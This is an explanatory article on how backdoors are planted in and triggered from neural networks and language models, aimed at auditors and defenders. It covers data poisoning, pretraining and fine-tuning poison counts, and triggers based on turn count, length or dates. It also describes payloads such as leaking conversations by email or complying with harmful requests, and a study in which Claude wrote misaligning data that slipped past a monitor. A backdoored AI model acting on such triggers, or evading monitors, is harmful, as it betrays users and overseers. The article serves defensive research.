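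A third tool, VeriCoq-IFT, follows the flow of information through the transistors without assuming a particular arrangement. Guo and colleagues criticise it for flagging harmless circuits. Bidmeshki and colleagues, some of whom developed the tool, accept that it produces some false positives but say it can detect capacitor-based triggers if the user labels the signals correctly. Their case is probably stronger, because two supposedly harmless arrangements worked as triggers in their simulations. However, both tools need a description of the circuit as it was built. If the foundry added the capacitor, it won't be in the owner's files, so someone has to recover the circuit from images of the chip first.

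## How does poisoned training data put a trigger into a model?

Attackers usually plant a trigger in a model through poisoned training examples that pair a pattern with a wrong answer, because a trained model has no written design where they could insert one. The model can fit both the poisoned and the ordinary examples by learning the normal task plus an exception for the pattern.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks. They considered customers who pay someone else to train a model because training can take weeks on many graphics processors. They built a handwritten-digit classifier with a backdoor, and then a classifier of US street signs that misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. A customer who tested such a network on ordinary images would see excellent accuracy. The attacker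 in this scenario runs the whole training process, and much of the later research is about what attackers with less access could do.

### One image through the patch formula

Researchers often write a patch trigger as

x′ = (1 − m)x + m d.

Here x is the original image, d is the attacker's pattern and x′ is the poisoned image. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern shows there.

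One example is a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten 3 in white on black, where black is 0 and white is 1. The pattern is white, and the mask is 1 in a three-by-three square in the bottom right corner and 0 in the other 775 pixels.

| Pixel | x | m | d | x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a stroke of the 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| In the background near the 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In the corner square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

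The result is the same 3 with a small white square in the corner. If the mask were 0.2 everywhere, each pixel's value would move a fifth of the way towards the pattern's value, and the trigger would be a faint overlay on the whole picture.

The attacker then labels the picture 7 and adds it to the training data, along with other digits that have the same square and the same wrong label.

### Why ordinary answers stay correct

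The simplest kind of digit reader scores each of the ten digits and picks the one with the highest score. Each pixel adds its brightness multiplied by a weight. Handwritten digits rarely reach the corner of the picture, so the nine pixels there are normally black and add nothing to any score, whatever their weights.

Suppose the clean 3 scores 9 for "3" and 2 for "7" (invented numbers), and the poisoned examples raise the weight from each corner pixel to "7" from 0 to 1. Adding the white square raises the score for "7" from 2 to 11, which is higher than the 9 for "3", so the reader outputs 7. Without the square, the scores are still 9 and 2.

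When the reader classifies a poisoned picture labelled 7 as a 3 during training, the correction strengthens the link to "7" from every bright pixel, including the strokes of the 3. The many clean 3s in the training data push the stroke weights back down. But their corners are black, and the weight from a black pixel gets no correction, so the increases from the poisoned pictures add up in the corner weights. A deep network does not separate its weights this neatly, but training similarly pushes it to rely on the square, because the poisoned pictures share it and the clean ones lack it.

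*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests logistic regression, which is essentially the simple reader above. The researchers poisoned 5% of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded 98.56% of the time, and clean accuracy changed by 0.05 percentage points, to 90.10%. Across all the classifiers and poisoning rates they tried, on digits and on pictures of clothing, the attack succeeded at least 96.67% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, when a fifth of the data was poisoned.

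In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how visible the trigger has to be for a model small enough to solve exactly. They look for the smallest trigger strength, α, that reaches a given attack success rate when a fraction π of one class is poisoned.

- If the model can only weigh features that were fixed in advance, α is proportional to π^(−1/2). An attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong.
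- If the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, α is proportional to π^(−1/4). The same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong.

In both cases, the change in clean accuracy depends on π², so it is tiny when π is small. A small amount of poisoned data slightly moves the boundary between the two classes, and one class gains about as many correct answers as the other loses.

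These results hold for a single artificial neuron and idealised data, and the analysis of feature learning generously assumes that the neuron starts out aligned with the trigger. However, when Seddik and Seddik trained real networks on three image datasets, the networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate. Auditors who base their estimates on simple linear models will probably expect triggers to be more visible than they are.

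### What the poisoner controls

In the digit example, the attacker must control both the picture and its label. An attacker who can change labels but not pictures needs a trigger that some pictures already contain, such as sunglasses in photographs of faces. Flipping labels without such a pattern tends to lower the model's overall accuracy, which is much easier to notice.

An attacker who can change pictures but not labels can add a white square to a 7 and leave it labelled 7, which looks fine to anyone checking labels. But the network can already recognise the 7 by its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the square. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two attacks of this kind succeeded in only 48% and 2% of cases when a tenth of the target class was poisoned. The researchers poisoned half the class in their main tests. Attackers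 can also make the natural features harder to recognise, so a reviewer should look for odd distortions concentrated in one class.

In a text model, the trigger can be a phrase and the wrong answer a written response, as with "Quartz ledger:" in Khilar's models. Companies often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and one dishonest contractor may be able to slip in poisoned ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative. A trigger can also depend on the length of the input, as in an example described in Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026).

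People who publish web pages have the weakest control, because they can't choose which pages a developer collects. Even so, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of training data.

### Routes that need no poisoned data

Someone who can edit the finished file of weights doesn't need to poison the training data. In the simple digit reader, they would type in nine new numbers. This is harder in a large network, where individual weights have no obvious meaning, but Seddik and Seddik list attacks on the weights among the established kinds of backdoor.

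A model also has an architecture, the sequence of operations that combine the weights with the input. An attacker could add an operation that checks the input for a pattern and sends the result straight to the output. A customer who retrained the model from scratch on clean data would change every weight but leave the extra operation in place. The altered circuits in *FINN-Tro* work similarly, leaving the customer's weights unchanged. An auditor has to read the code that defines the model to find this kind of backdoor, because the training data may be clean.

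### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe poison as a share of the training data. One earlier study of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a language model) assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% of which is 260 million. If attackers always needed a fixed share, the size of the training data would give large models some protection.

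Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the number of poisoned documents required doesn't grow with the size of the model, at least for a simple backdoor. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power well, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

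The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Each one contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then random tokens. To test the trained models, the researchers gave them 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' output. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

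The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that they raised perplexity by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes are hard to tell apart.

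Souly and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models learn more from each example, which might offset the diluting effect of the extra clean text they read. Clean documents also don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to contradict the rule, just as clean digits don't change the corner weights. Clean training can still weaken a backdoor, though. When the researchers planted another one, which made a model switch from English to German, and then continued training on clean text only, the attack's success rate slowly fell.

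They planted that second backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, by resuming its training from the halfway point. They varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The examples were less effective when many were packed into the same training step, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate corrections to learn the rule.

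Fine-tuning gave similar results with a more harmful payload. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack worked. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a trigger in a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot.

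The number 250 is easy to over-interpret. It comes from the pretraining experiments, where the payload was harmless and probably among the easiest to learn, and the largest model was small by commercial standards. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

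### Do harmful payloads need more poison?

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the study makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

The most direct follow-up suggests this caution is right. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

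The backdoor survived all of the clean post-training when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. The largest model produced the command in response to 92.7% of triggered prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the command appears in any of 32 attempts. They argue that this is fair because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times, but it makes the figures look high. If every prompt were equally susceptible, 10.5% would mean that about one attempt in 290 succeeded.

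The poison had almost no effect on performance when the trigger was absent. The agents never produced the command on a standard set of ordinary tasks, and the poisoned and clean models scored 58.5% and 58.3% on general benchmarks after pretraining. Attack success was low right after pretraining. It rose only when clean fine-tuning taught the models the format of a conversation, so a developer who tests for backdoors before that stage could miss them.

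Poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose also worked much better than poison that imitated conversations, 92.7% against 3.2% for the file-path trigger. A filter that looks only for planted conversations would therefore miss the more effective kind.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used. The rare string now worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A few thousand documents can make a model show a dangerous behaviour occasionally, but this is far from a reliable attack.

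Fine-tuning experiments confirm that the number of poisoned examples needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to teach an agent a hidden use of one of its software tools. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights.

| Study | What received the poison | Poisoned examples | Outcome |
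|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | An adapter, in fine-tuning | 15 | Barely above chance |
| | | 19 | About 50% success |
| | | 23 | More than 90% success |
| Souly and colleagues | Models of four sizes, in pretraining | 100 | No backdoor |
| | | 250 | Gibberish at every size |
| *SilentCall* | An agent, in fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 | No backdoor in any run |
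| | | About 1,000 | Backdoor in many runs |
| Hu and colleagues | An agent, in pretraining | 2,500 | 1.4% success in 32 attempts |

In several of these studies, a backdoor goes from absent to working over a fairly narrow range of poison amounts. In *SilentCall*, whether a run near the threshold succeeded depended on the random starting conditions, and the usual measure of training progress gave no warning. A filter that removes only some of the poison can therefore still help if what remains falls below the threshold, but a defender won't know where the threshold is.

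Larger models may also be easier to poison. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* found a similar trend in fine-tuning across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that gives a model a hidden preference, and reports that the attack's strength depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. In its example, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, both 40% poison. This comparison alone doesn't settle the question, because the result would be the same if 2,000 examples were already more than enough. But it is a reason not to assume that a near-constant number is enough for every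 kind of poison.

### Poison that looks harmless

Developers screen training data for harmful content, but two studies from late 2026 show why checking each example on its own may not be enough.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning broadly harmful in its behaviour. The data also had to pass an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in practice. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

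The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor. An outside contributor normally can't do that, and the monitor is only one of several defences. The goal was general misbehaviour rather than a payload behind a trigger, so the study is better evidence of a gap in screening than of how often screening misses a backdoor.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In one experiment, they took a small network that could already read digits and fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, all labelled 7, with a white patch in the corner like the 3 above. They also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they then added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7.

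Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this figure to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network called at most 0.3% of the test pictures a 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the amount of data does not explain the increase.

The likely reason is that every patched picture in the original data also showed a digit from 0 to 4, so either the patch or the digit's shape could explain the label 7. Clean pictures of 0 to 4 rule out the shape, so the network learns to rely on the patch. In the simple digit reader, clean 3s had the same effect by pushing the stroke weights back.

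Language models showed the same effect. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of a model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy on those lists. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 similar lists written without the instruction, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

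In a third experiment, they fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a system prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure under the same prompt was 15.7% when most of the training examples were clean ones with an ordinary prompt.

Clean data does not always help an attacker. Clarke and colleagues cite studies in which it weakened the poison or made no difference. In their own work, it helped most when it closely resembled the poisoned examples, and general instruction data did not strengthen the backdoor in the German experiment. With enough poisoned examples, one of their models learned the backdoor without any clean data. They used small models and built the data themselves, so it is unclear how often clean data would strengthen a backdoor by chance in a commercial model. Still, an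 auditor who fine-tunes a test model on one supplier's data alone may miss a backdoor, and would have to repeat the test with the rest of the training data mixed in.

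## Can a trained model count how often it has been used?

A trained model with fixed weights cannot count its own uses. It computes each answer from the weights and the present input, and answering changes neither of them. The answer y follows a probability distribution P(y | x, θ), where x is the input and θ is the weights, so the number of earlier uses has no effect on it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same input may differ, but the probability of each answer stays the same however many times the model has been used.

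The network holds temporary results while it works on an answer, but according to the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), these typically disappear once the run ends. A trigger that counts uses therefore has to get its count from somewhere else: the conversation so far, a memory file, the internal state of a recurrent network, the software around the model, or the chip it runs on. The best-tested examples use the conversation.

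### Counting the turns of a conversation

A chat model receives the whole conversation again before each reply, joined into one text with markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. The input for the ninth reply therefore contains eight earlier replies, and a model can learn to respond to that number as it would to any other pattern in its input.

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, trained four open chat models to do this. Their trigger is a function of the turn number t:

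g(t) = 1 if t is in T, and 0 otherwise.

T is the set of turns the attacker chose, and the payload occurs when g(t) = 1. In the main experiment, T contains the ninth turn and every later turn. The models answered normally eight times and then replied to everything with the same sentence. The average attack success rate was 98.1%, and the models almost never produced the sentence early.

The attacker in this study alters the training code rather than the training data. The code normally compares the model's output with the answer in the data, but the altered version substitutes a different answer at the chosen turns. The stored conversations are unchanged, so an auditor who read all of them would not find the attack.

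A model might have learned to respond to the length of the text instead of the number of turns. To check, Lu and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model ninth-turn inputs averaging about 1,800, 3,000 and 3,900 tokens. The attack succeeded at least 96.9% of the time at each length. With eighth-turn inputs of about 3,800 tokens, the model behaved normally 99.84% of the time, so it was mostly responding to the number of turns.

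The researchers also tested seven defences. The table gives the attack success rate without a defence and with five of them.

| Model | No defence | Removing unusual words | Further training | Storing weights less precisely | Renaming the speakers | Reformatting 60% of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 96% | 95% | 96% | 98% | 86% | 39% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99% | 100% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 39% |
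| Mistral 7B | 98% | 98% | 71% | 99% | 100% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 99% | 99% | 97% | 87% | 99% | 46% |

Translating the user's messages into another language and back was as ineffective as removing unusual words, because the trigger is not in the words. Pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, worked only with the LLaMA model, where it reduced attack success to 52% but also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 0.461 to 0.350.

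Reformatting a conversation changes the markers between messages but keeps the words. The attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time on reformatted conversations. However, reformatting every conversation cut the general knowledge score by about 46%, too large a loss for a product in regular use, and a clean model lost about as much. An auditor could still use reformatting as a test. If a model gives strange answers late in a conversation, and they disappear when the same conversation is in another format, a turn trigger is a plausible explanation.

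A simpler test is to hold longer conversations. The count restarts with each conversation and can't exceed the number of turns that fit into the model's input. The ninth-turn inputs above contained roughly 200 to 430 tokens per turn, so a model that accepts 128,000 tokens has room for about 300 to 600 turns of that size. One scripted conversation of that length covers every possible turn number. Testers can also give the model a prepared transcript with 100 earlier turns and ask for the next reply. This lets them set the count to any value, much as they can with a date.

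Testing a model with long conversations works less well if the trigger is mixed. Lu and colleagues also built a version that activates only if the conversation has reached its ninth turn and the user's message contains a particular string. It succeeded about as often as the version triggered by turn count alone, but a long conversation without the string would not set it off.

Testers would also have trouble noticing a less obvious payload. In another version, the models still answered correctly from the ninth turn onwards, but in only one sentence. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 rated these answers about three points lower than a clean model's for three of the models, and 1.9 points lower for the fourth. A user might easily blame the shorter answers on the length of the conversation.

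### Responding to length

A length trigger fires when the input reaches a certain number of tokens. Input length is a rough measure of how many messages a user has sent, because a conversation gets longer with each one, but a user who pastes in a long document can reach the threshold in a single message.

Models can learn a trigger that activates when the input is long enough because they have to keep track of where each word is. Without position information, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would treat the same words in a different order as the same sentence. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used this information to plant length triggers in four open models. With poisoned examples whose only trigger was their length, they reached attack success rates above 96% on a news-sorting task.

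In their most worrying experiment, the backdoored model can call software tools, including one that sends email. Once a conversation is long enough, the model writes a command to email the conversation to the attacker, even if the user hasn't typed anything unusual.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Model wrote the email command | Command contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 tokens | 100 | 1% | 1% |
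| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78% | 75% |

The attack succeeded in only three quarters of the longest conversations. With just 32 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched, so a success doesn't prove that the whole conversation would have leaked. The command does harm only if the surrounding software carries it out, and a program that asks the user before sending an email would probably expose the attack. The researchers call the attack a proof of concept, which seems fair.

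Seven hundred tokens is about 500 English words, so an ordinary test conversation would often set off this backdoor. But most standard tests consist of a single short question and would miss it.

The threshold that a model learns is also blurred, whereas the comparator in a digital circuit fires at exactly the set number. In a second experiment, the payload was to reveal the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. The threshold was 64 tokens, but the model revealed the prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and did not reveal it every time until 67. This blur helps testers, who may see a few odd answers before they reach the threshold.

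To find out what triggered the model, Wen and colleagues took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below a threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers that the software assigns to the tokens. Adding the same amount to every position made no difference. Doubling the distance between positions raised the share of inputs that received the attacker's label from 24%, about what one would expect from the news articles themselves, to 82%, and tripling it raised the share to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distances between tokens, and an auditor who can change the position numbers may be able to imitate a long input with a short one.

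The backdoor partly survived further training. The researchers trained the model that revealed its system prompt on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor.

None of this makes length triggers especially hard to find. Wen and colleagues suggest asking similar questions at different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. Few people have done this because they had no reason to until recently.

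### Carrying information in the model's own answers

A model's earlier answers are part of the conversation, so they can store information for later turns. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, built a backdoor that stores information in a single word. A harmless first question leads the model to use the word in its answer. If the user then makes a harmful request, the model complies instead of refusing. The word stores one bit, which is lost when the user starts a new conversation.

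The reported attack success rates of 84% to 100% cover only the cases in which the word appeared. The first question produced the word between 22% and 65% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of poison. For the LLaMA-2 model with 5% poison, the word appeared in 60% of cases and the attack then succeeded in 94% of those, so the full sequence worked about 56% of the time.

Information can also pass from one conversation to another. Someone might ask a model for code and later paste it into a new conversation to have it changed. In *Position: Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) show how this could support a counter. They instructed a model to add an invisible mark to everything it wrote and to copy any marks it found in its input. The number of marks then equaled the number of times the text had passed through the model.

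This count is stored in the text, not in the model. Another user's document has a separate count, and going back to an older copy restores its older count. Salem and colleagues therefore describe the number of marks as a minimum.

They also trained six small open models on a more elaborate version, which keeps a checklist of eight signs of financial trouble, such as missed wages or a lost lawsuit, and recommends a fictional cryptocurrency once the checklist is complete. The models recommended it in 90% to 98% of the cases with a complete checklist, and in fewer than 2% of the others.

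These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work over many conversations. The researchers tested single steps with prepared checklists, and the trained models updated the checklist correctly in about 90% of those steps. If mistakes were independent and permanent, a checklist would have about a 43% chance of getting through eight steps intact (0.9^8) and about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50. These estimates are somewhat low, because a sign that the model missed may come up again. Even so, this method is unlikely to count reliably to 10,000.

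Software can erase the marks by removing invisible characters from the text. Salem and colleagues warn that a model could also hide information in its choice of words, which is harder to remove. But such codes carry only a few bits per sentence and are harder for models to learn.

### Memory files and recurrent networks

Many assistants now save notes about their users and read them in later conversations. A number saved in those notes could last for years, and a model with fixed weights could respond to it because the software puts the notes into the model's input.

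Experiments have shown that harmful notes can persist in this way. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. According to a summary by the software company Promptfoo, also titled *Hidden in Memory* (2026), an attacker's document can make an assistant save a false memory about its user, which the assistant may later retrieve and act on in a separate conversation. The affected models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

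This attack needs no backdoor in the weights and doesn't count anything. No published experiment appears to have tested an agent that counts its uses in a memory file and misbehaves at a set number. Such an agent would probably not be hard to build, since models can already follow instructions to update a checklist. The counter would also be fairly easy to discover if the owner can read the file, because a number that goes up with every conversation would look suspicious.

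A recurrent network could also, in principle, keep a count, because it processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Programs normally clear this state before they start a new sequence, but a network that monitors a machine without interruption might run on one sequence for months and keep its state throughout. Nobody seems to have published a test of a counting trigger in such a network, so it is unclear how high one could reliably count.

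### Counters in the software around the model

The most direct way to give a model a counter is to add one to the program that runs it. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached a small module to BERT, an older language model, which they used to classify short texts. The module counts inputs that contain a particular combination of rare words. Until the count reaches 500, the module hides those words from the model, which classifies the text normally. After that, it pushes the model's scores strongly towards the attacker's answer whenever the words appear.

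The counter worked about as intended. There were almost no successful attacks before the 500th triggered input, apart from a few between 400 and 500. Afterwards, the attack success rate was between 98.7% and 100% on four collections of texts. (The parameters in the paper would give a threshold of 22 under its own formula, so they must contain a mistake, but the measured results change at 500.)

Ding and colleagues point out that a delay would let attackers use common words as triggers. A backdoor that fired immediately on every text containing "the" would make the model fail its first accuracy test, but with a delay the model could pass months of tests first. The researchers tested only rare words, though, because hardly any inputs lack a common word, which leaves too few for measuring clean accuracy.

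The count returns to zero whenever someone reloads the model, so a company that restarts its servers every night may never reach the threshold. If the company spreads requests over 20 copies of the model, each copy keeps its own count. An attacker could save the count to disk, but that would give an inspector one more thing to find. Ding and colleagues accept that a person who examines the model's structure by hand could discover the module even without a saved count.

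*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) splits the backdoor between the model's weights and the software around it. A small program outside the model counts how many of eight ordinary trigger words have appeared so far. It then adds a hidden token to the input that determines how badly the model behaves, in four stages.

| Trigger words seen so far | Reasoning | Final answer |
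|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 3 or 4 | Missing a necessary step | Correct |
| 5 or 6 | Wrong | Correct |
| 7 or 8 | Wrong | Wrong |

A tester who checks only the final answers would see nothing wrong until the last stage. At that stage, the three models gave the intended wrong reasoning and wrong answer in 92% to 99% of cases on average, depending on the type of question.

The researchers then removed the hidden tokens, and success at the last stage fell from 97% to 1% on one set of questions and from 99% to 50% on another. The weights contained the four kinds of behaviour, but the model depended on the outside program to track which stage it had reached. This experiment is good evidence for the argument from fixed weights.

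A counter can also sit in the chip that runs the model, as in the *FINN-Tro* circuits.

### Dates and future events

A model with fixed weights has no clock either, but it can respond to a date in its input. Many chat services add today's date to the system prompt so that the model can answer questions about it. Imu and colleagues list several backdoors triggered by dates, including those in *Sleeper Agents* and *Sleeper Cell*. *Sleeper Agents* uses the year stated in the prompt as the trigger, and *Sleeper Cell* applies a similar condition to models that use software tools.

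A future-event trigger can work without an explicit date. A model's training data includes no news from after the data was collected, so an attacker could try to train the model to misbehave when a text describes events it doesn't recognise, such as the result of a later election. The developer's ordinary tests before release would contain few such texts, but users would unknowingly supply them afterwards.

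These triggers can wait for years without storing any state, because the information that activates them comes from outside the model. Unlike a counter, they can make all copies of a model start to misbehave on the same day, including a copy that nobody has used before, and a reset has no effect on them. But a date trigger does nothing in a system that never gives the model the date.

Testers can look for a date trigger by writing different dates into the prompt. For a future-event trigger, they can use invented news or real news from after the training data ends. A future-event trigger is also likely to misfire early, since a model may not recognise an obscure past event and may mistake fiction or a hypothetical question for news. These misfires give testers another chance to notice the trigger.

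### Firing at random

An attacker who wants a delay but has nowhere to store a count can use chance instead. If the payload activates with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, the average wait for the first activation is 1/p uses. The chance of N uses without an activation is (1 − p)^N, as with random tests for an input trigger.

If each use independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the payload, the average wait is 100,000 uses. A test of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of never triggering it. Testers would need about 300,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

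A language model needs no extra parts to activate a payload at random, because it already chooses its words that way. Training only has to give the beginning of the payload a very small probability. An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so it would need an outside source of randomness. It could instead misclassify one picture in 100,000 based on an obscure pattern in the pixels, but that would be an input trigger.

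A random trigger's chance of firing doesn't depend on past uses, so after 10,000 clean tests the expected wait is still 100,000 uses. Like a chip timer that fires on a single match, a random trigger is too unpredictable for a planned delay.

The lack of memory also helps testers. Unlike with a counter, resets don't matter and tests on different copies add up. Ten testers who each run their own copy 10,000 times have a 63% chance of finding this payload. Testers who can see the probability the model gives each word may not have to wait for the payload at all, because the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can work with probabilities this small. An owner can also set the model to always choose the most likely word, so that a payload this improbable would never appear.

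Ding and colleagues use the same formula to argue that blind testing is unlikely to expose their delayed backdoor. The formula fits random firing better than it fits their counter, because each test that contains their trigger words advances the count. Running 500 such tests without a reload would almost certainly set off the payload.

How rare a random payload seems depends on how many answers the observer sees. A service that gives a million answers a day would produce the payload about ten times a day, with the first appearing after about two and a half hours on average. A person who asks 20 questions a day would wait almost 14 years on average to see it, and would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. An attacker therefore can't use this method to make a popular service fail only after a year of normal operation.

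### Which counts can last?

Counts of a conversation's turns or length reset with each new conversation, so they can't measure how long a product has been in use. A count can last for a product's lifetime only if something saves it between conversations and keeps it through a restart.

| Where the count is | What sets it back | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Turns or length of the conversation | A new conversation | One conversation |
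| Hidden marks in a document | Removing the marks or using an older copy | As long as people keep giving the document to the model |
| State of a recurrent network | A new sequence or a restart | Usually one sequence |
| Added module in working memory | Reloading the model | Until the next restart |
| Memory file or database | Deleting or changing the entry | The product's lifetime |
| Register in the chip | Cutting the power | Until the next power cut |
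| Flash memory in the device | Overwriting the stored number | The product's lifetime |

The weights can't store the count, but they can contain the payload while another part does the counting, as in the experiment by Imu and colleagues. An auditor who runs the weights in a clean program would then be testing a model that never receives the signal that activates the payload.

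## How can a model pass inspection and change once it is installed?

A backdoor's trigger can have two parts: a pattern in the input and a second condition, such as a particular chip, a round of fine-tuning or a coarser number format. An inspector who has only the model's weights file can try the right pattern and still get a correct answer, because the second condition is missing. Customers often create that condition when they install the model, without the attacker doing anything more, because they have to run it on some chip and many fine-tune or compress it first.

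### HAMLOCK: a backdoor split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* is about small devices that run an image classifier on a custom chip. In one scenario, the customer downloads a model that the attacker has altered and sends it to a dishonest chip manufacturer. In the other, the customer trains a clean model and the manufacturer alters it. Either way, the backdoor has three parts.

1. In the model, up to three neurons (units that each compute one number) give an unusually large number when a small square pattern is in the picture. The model still classifies the picture correctly.
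2. On the chip, one added circuit checks whether those numbers are large.
3. If they are, a second circuit raises the score of the class that the attacker chose.

The circuits can be tiny because the chip stores each number in a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and some digits. The exponent alone gives the number's rough size, so the first circuit only needs to read the sign or the exponent. The second circuit adds to the exponent of the chosen score, which doubles the score for each 1 added. If a picture of a 3 scores 9 for "3" and 2 for "7", adding 3 to the exponent of the second score turns the 2 into 16, and the model's answer becomes 7.

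The researchers tested versions with one altered neuron and versions with three. The table shows the attack success rates, given as ranges where they used more than one network or method.

| Pictures | Without the altered chip | With it, one neuron | With it, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0 to 0.2% | 100% | 96.8% to 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.5% to 0.6% | 100% | 93.6% to 96.0% |
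| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0% to 97.0% |

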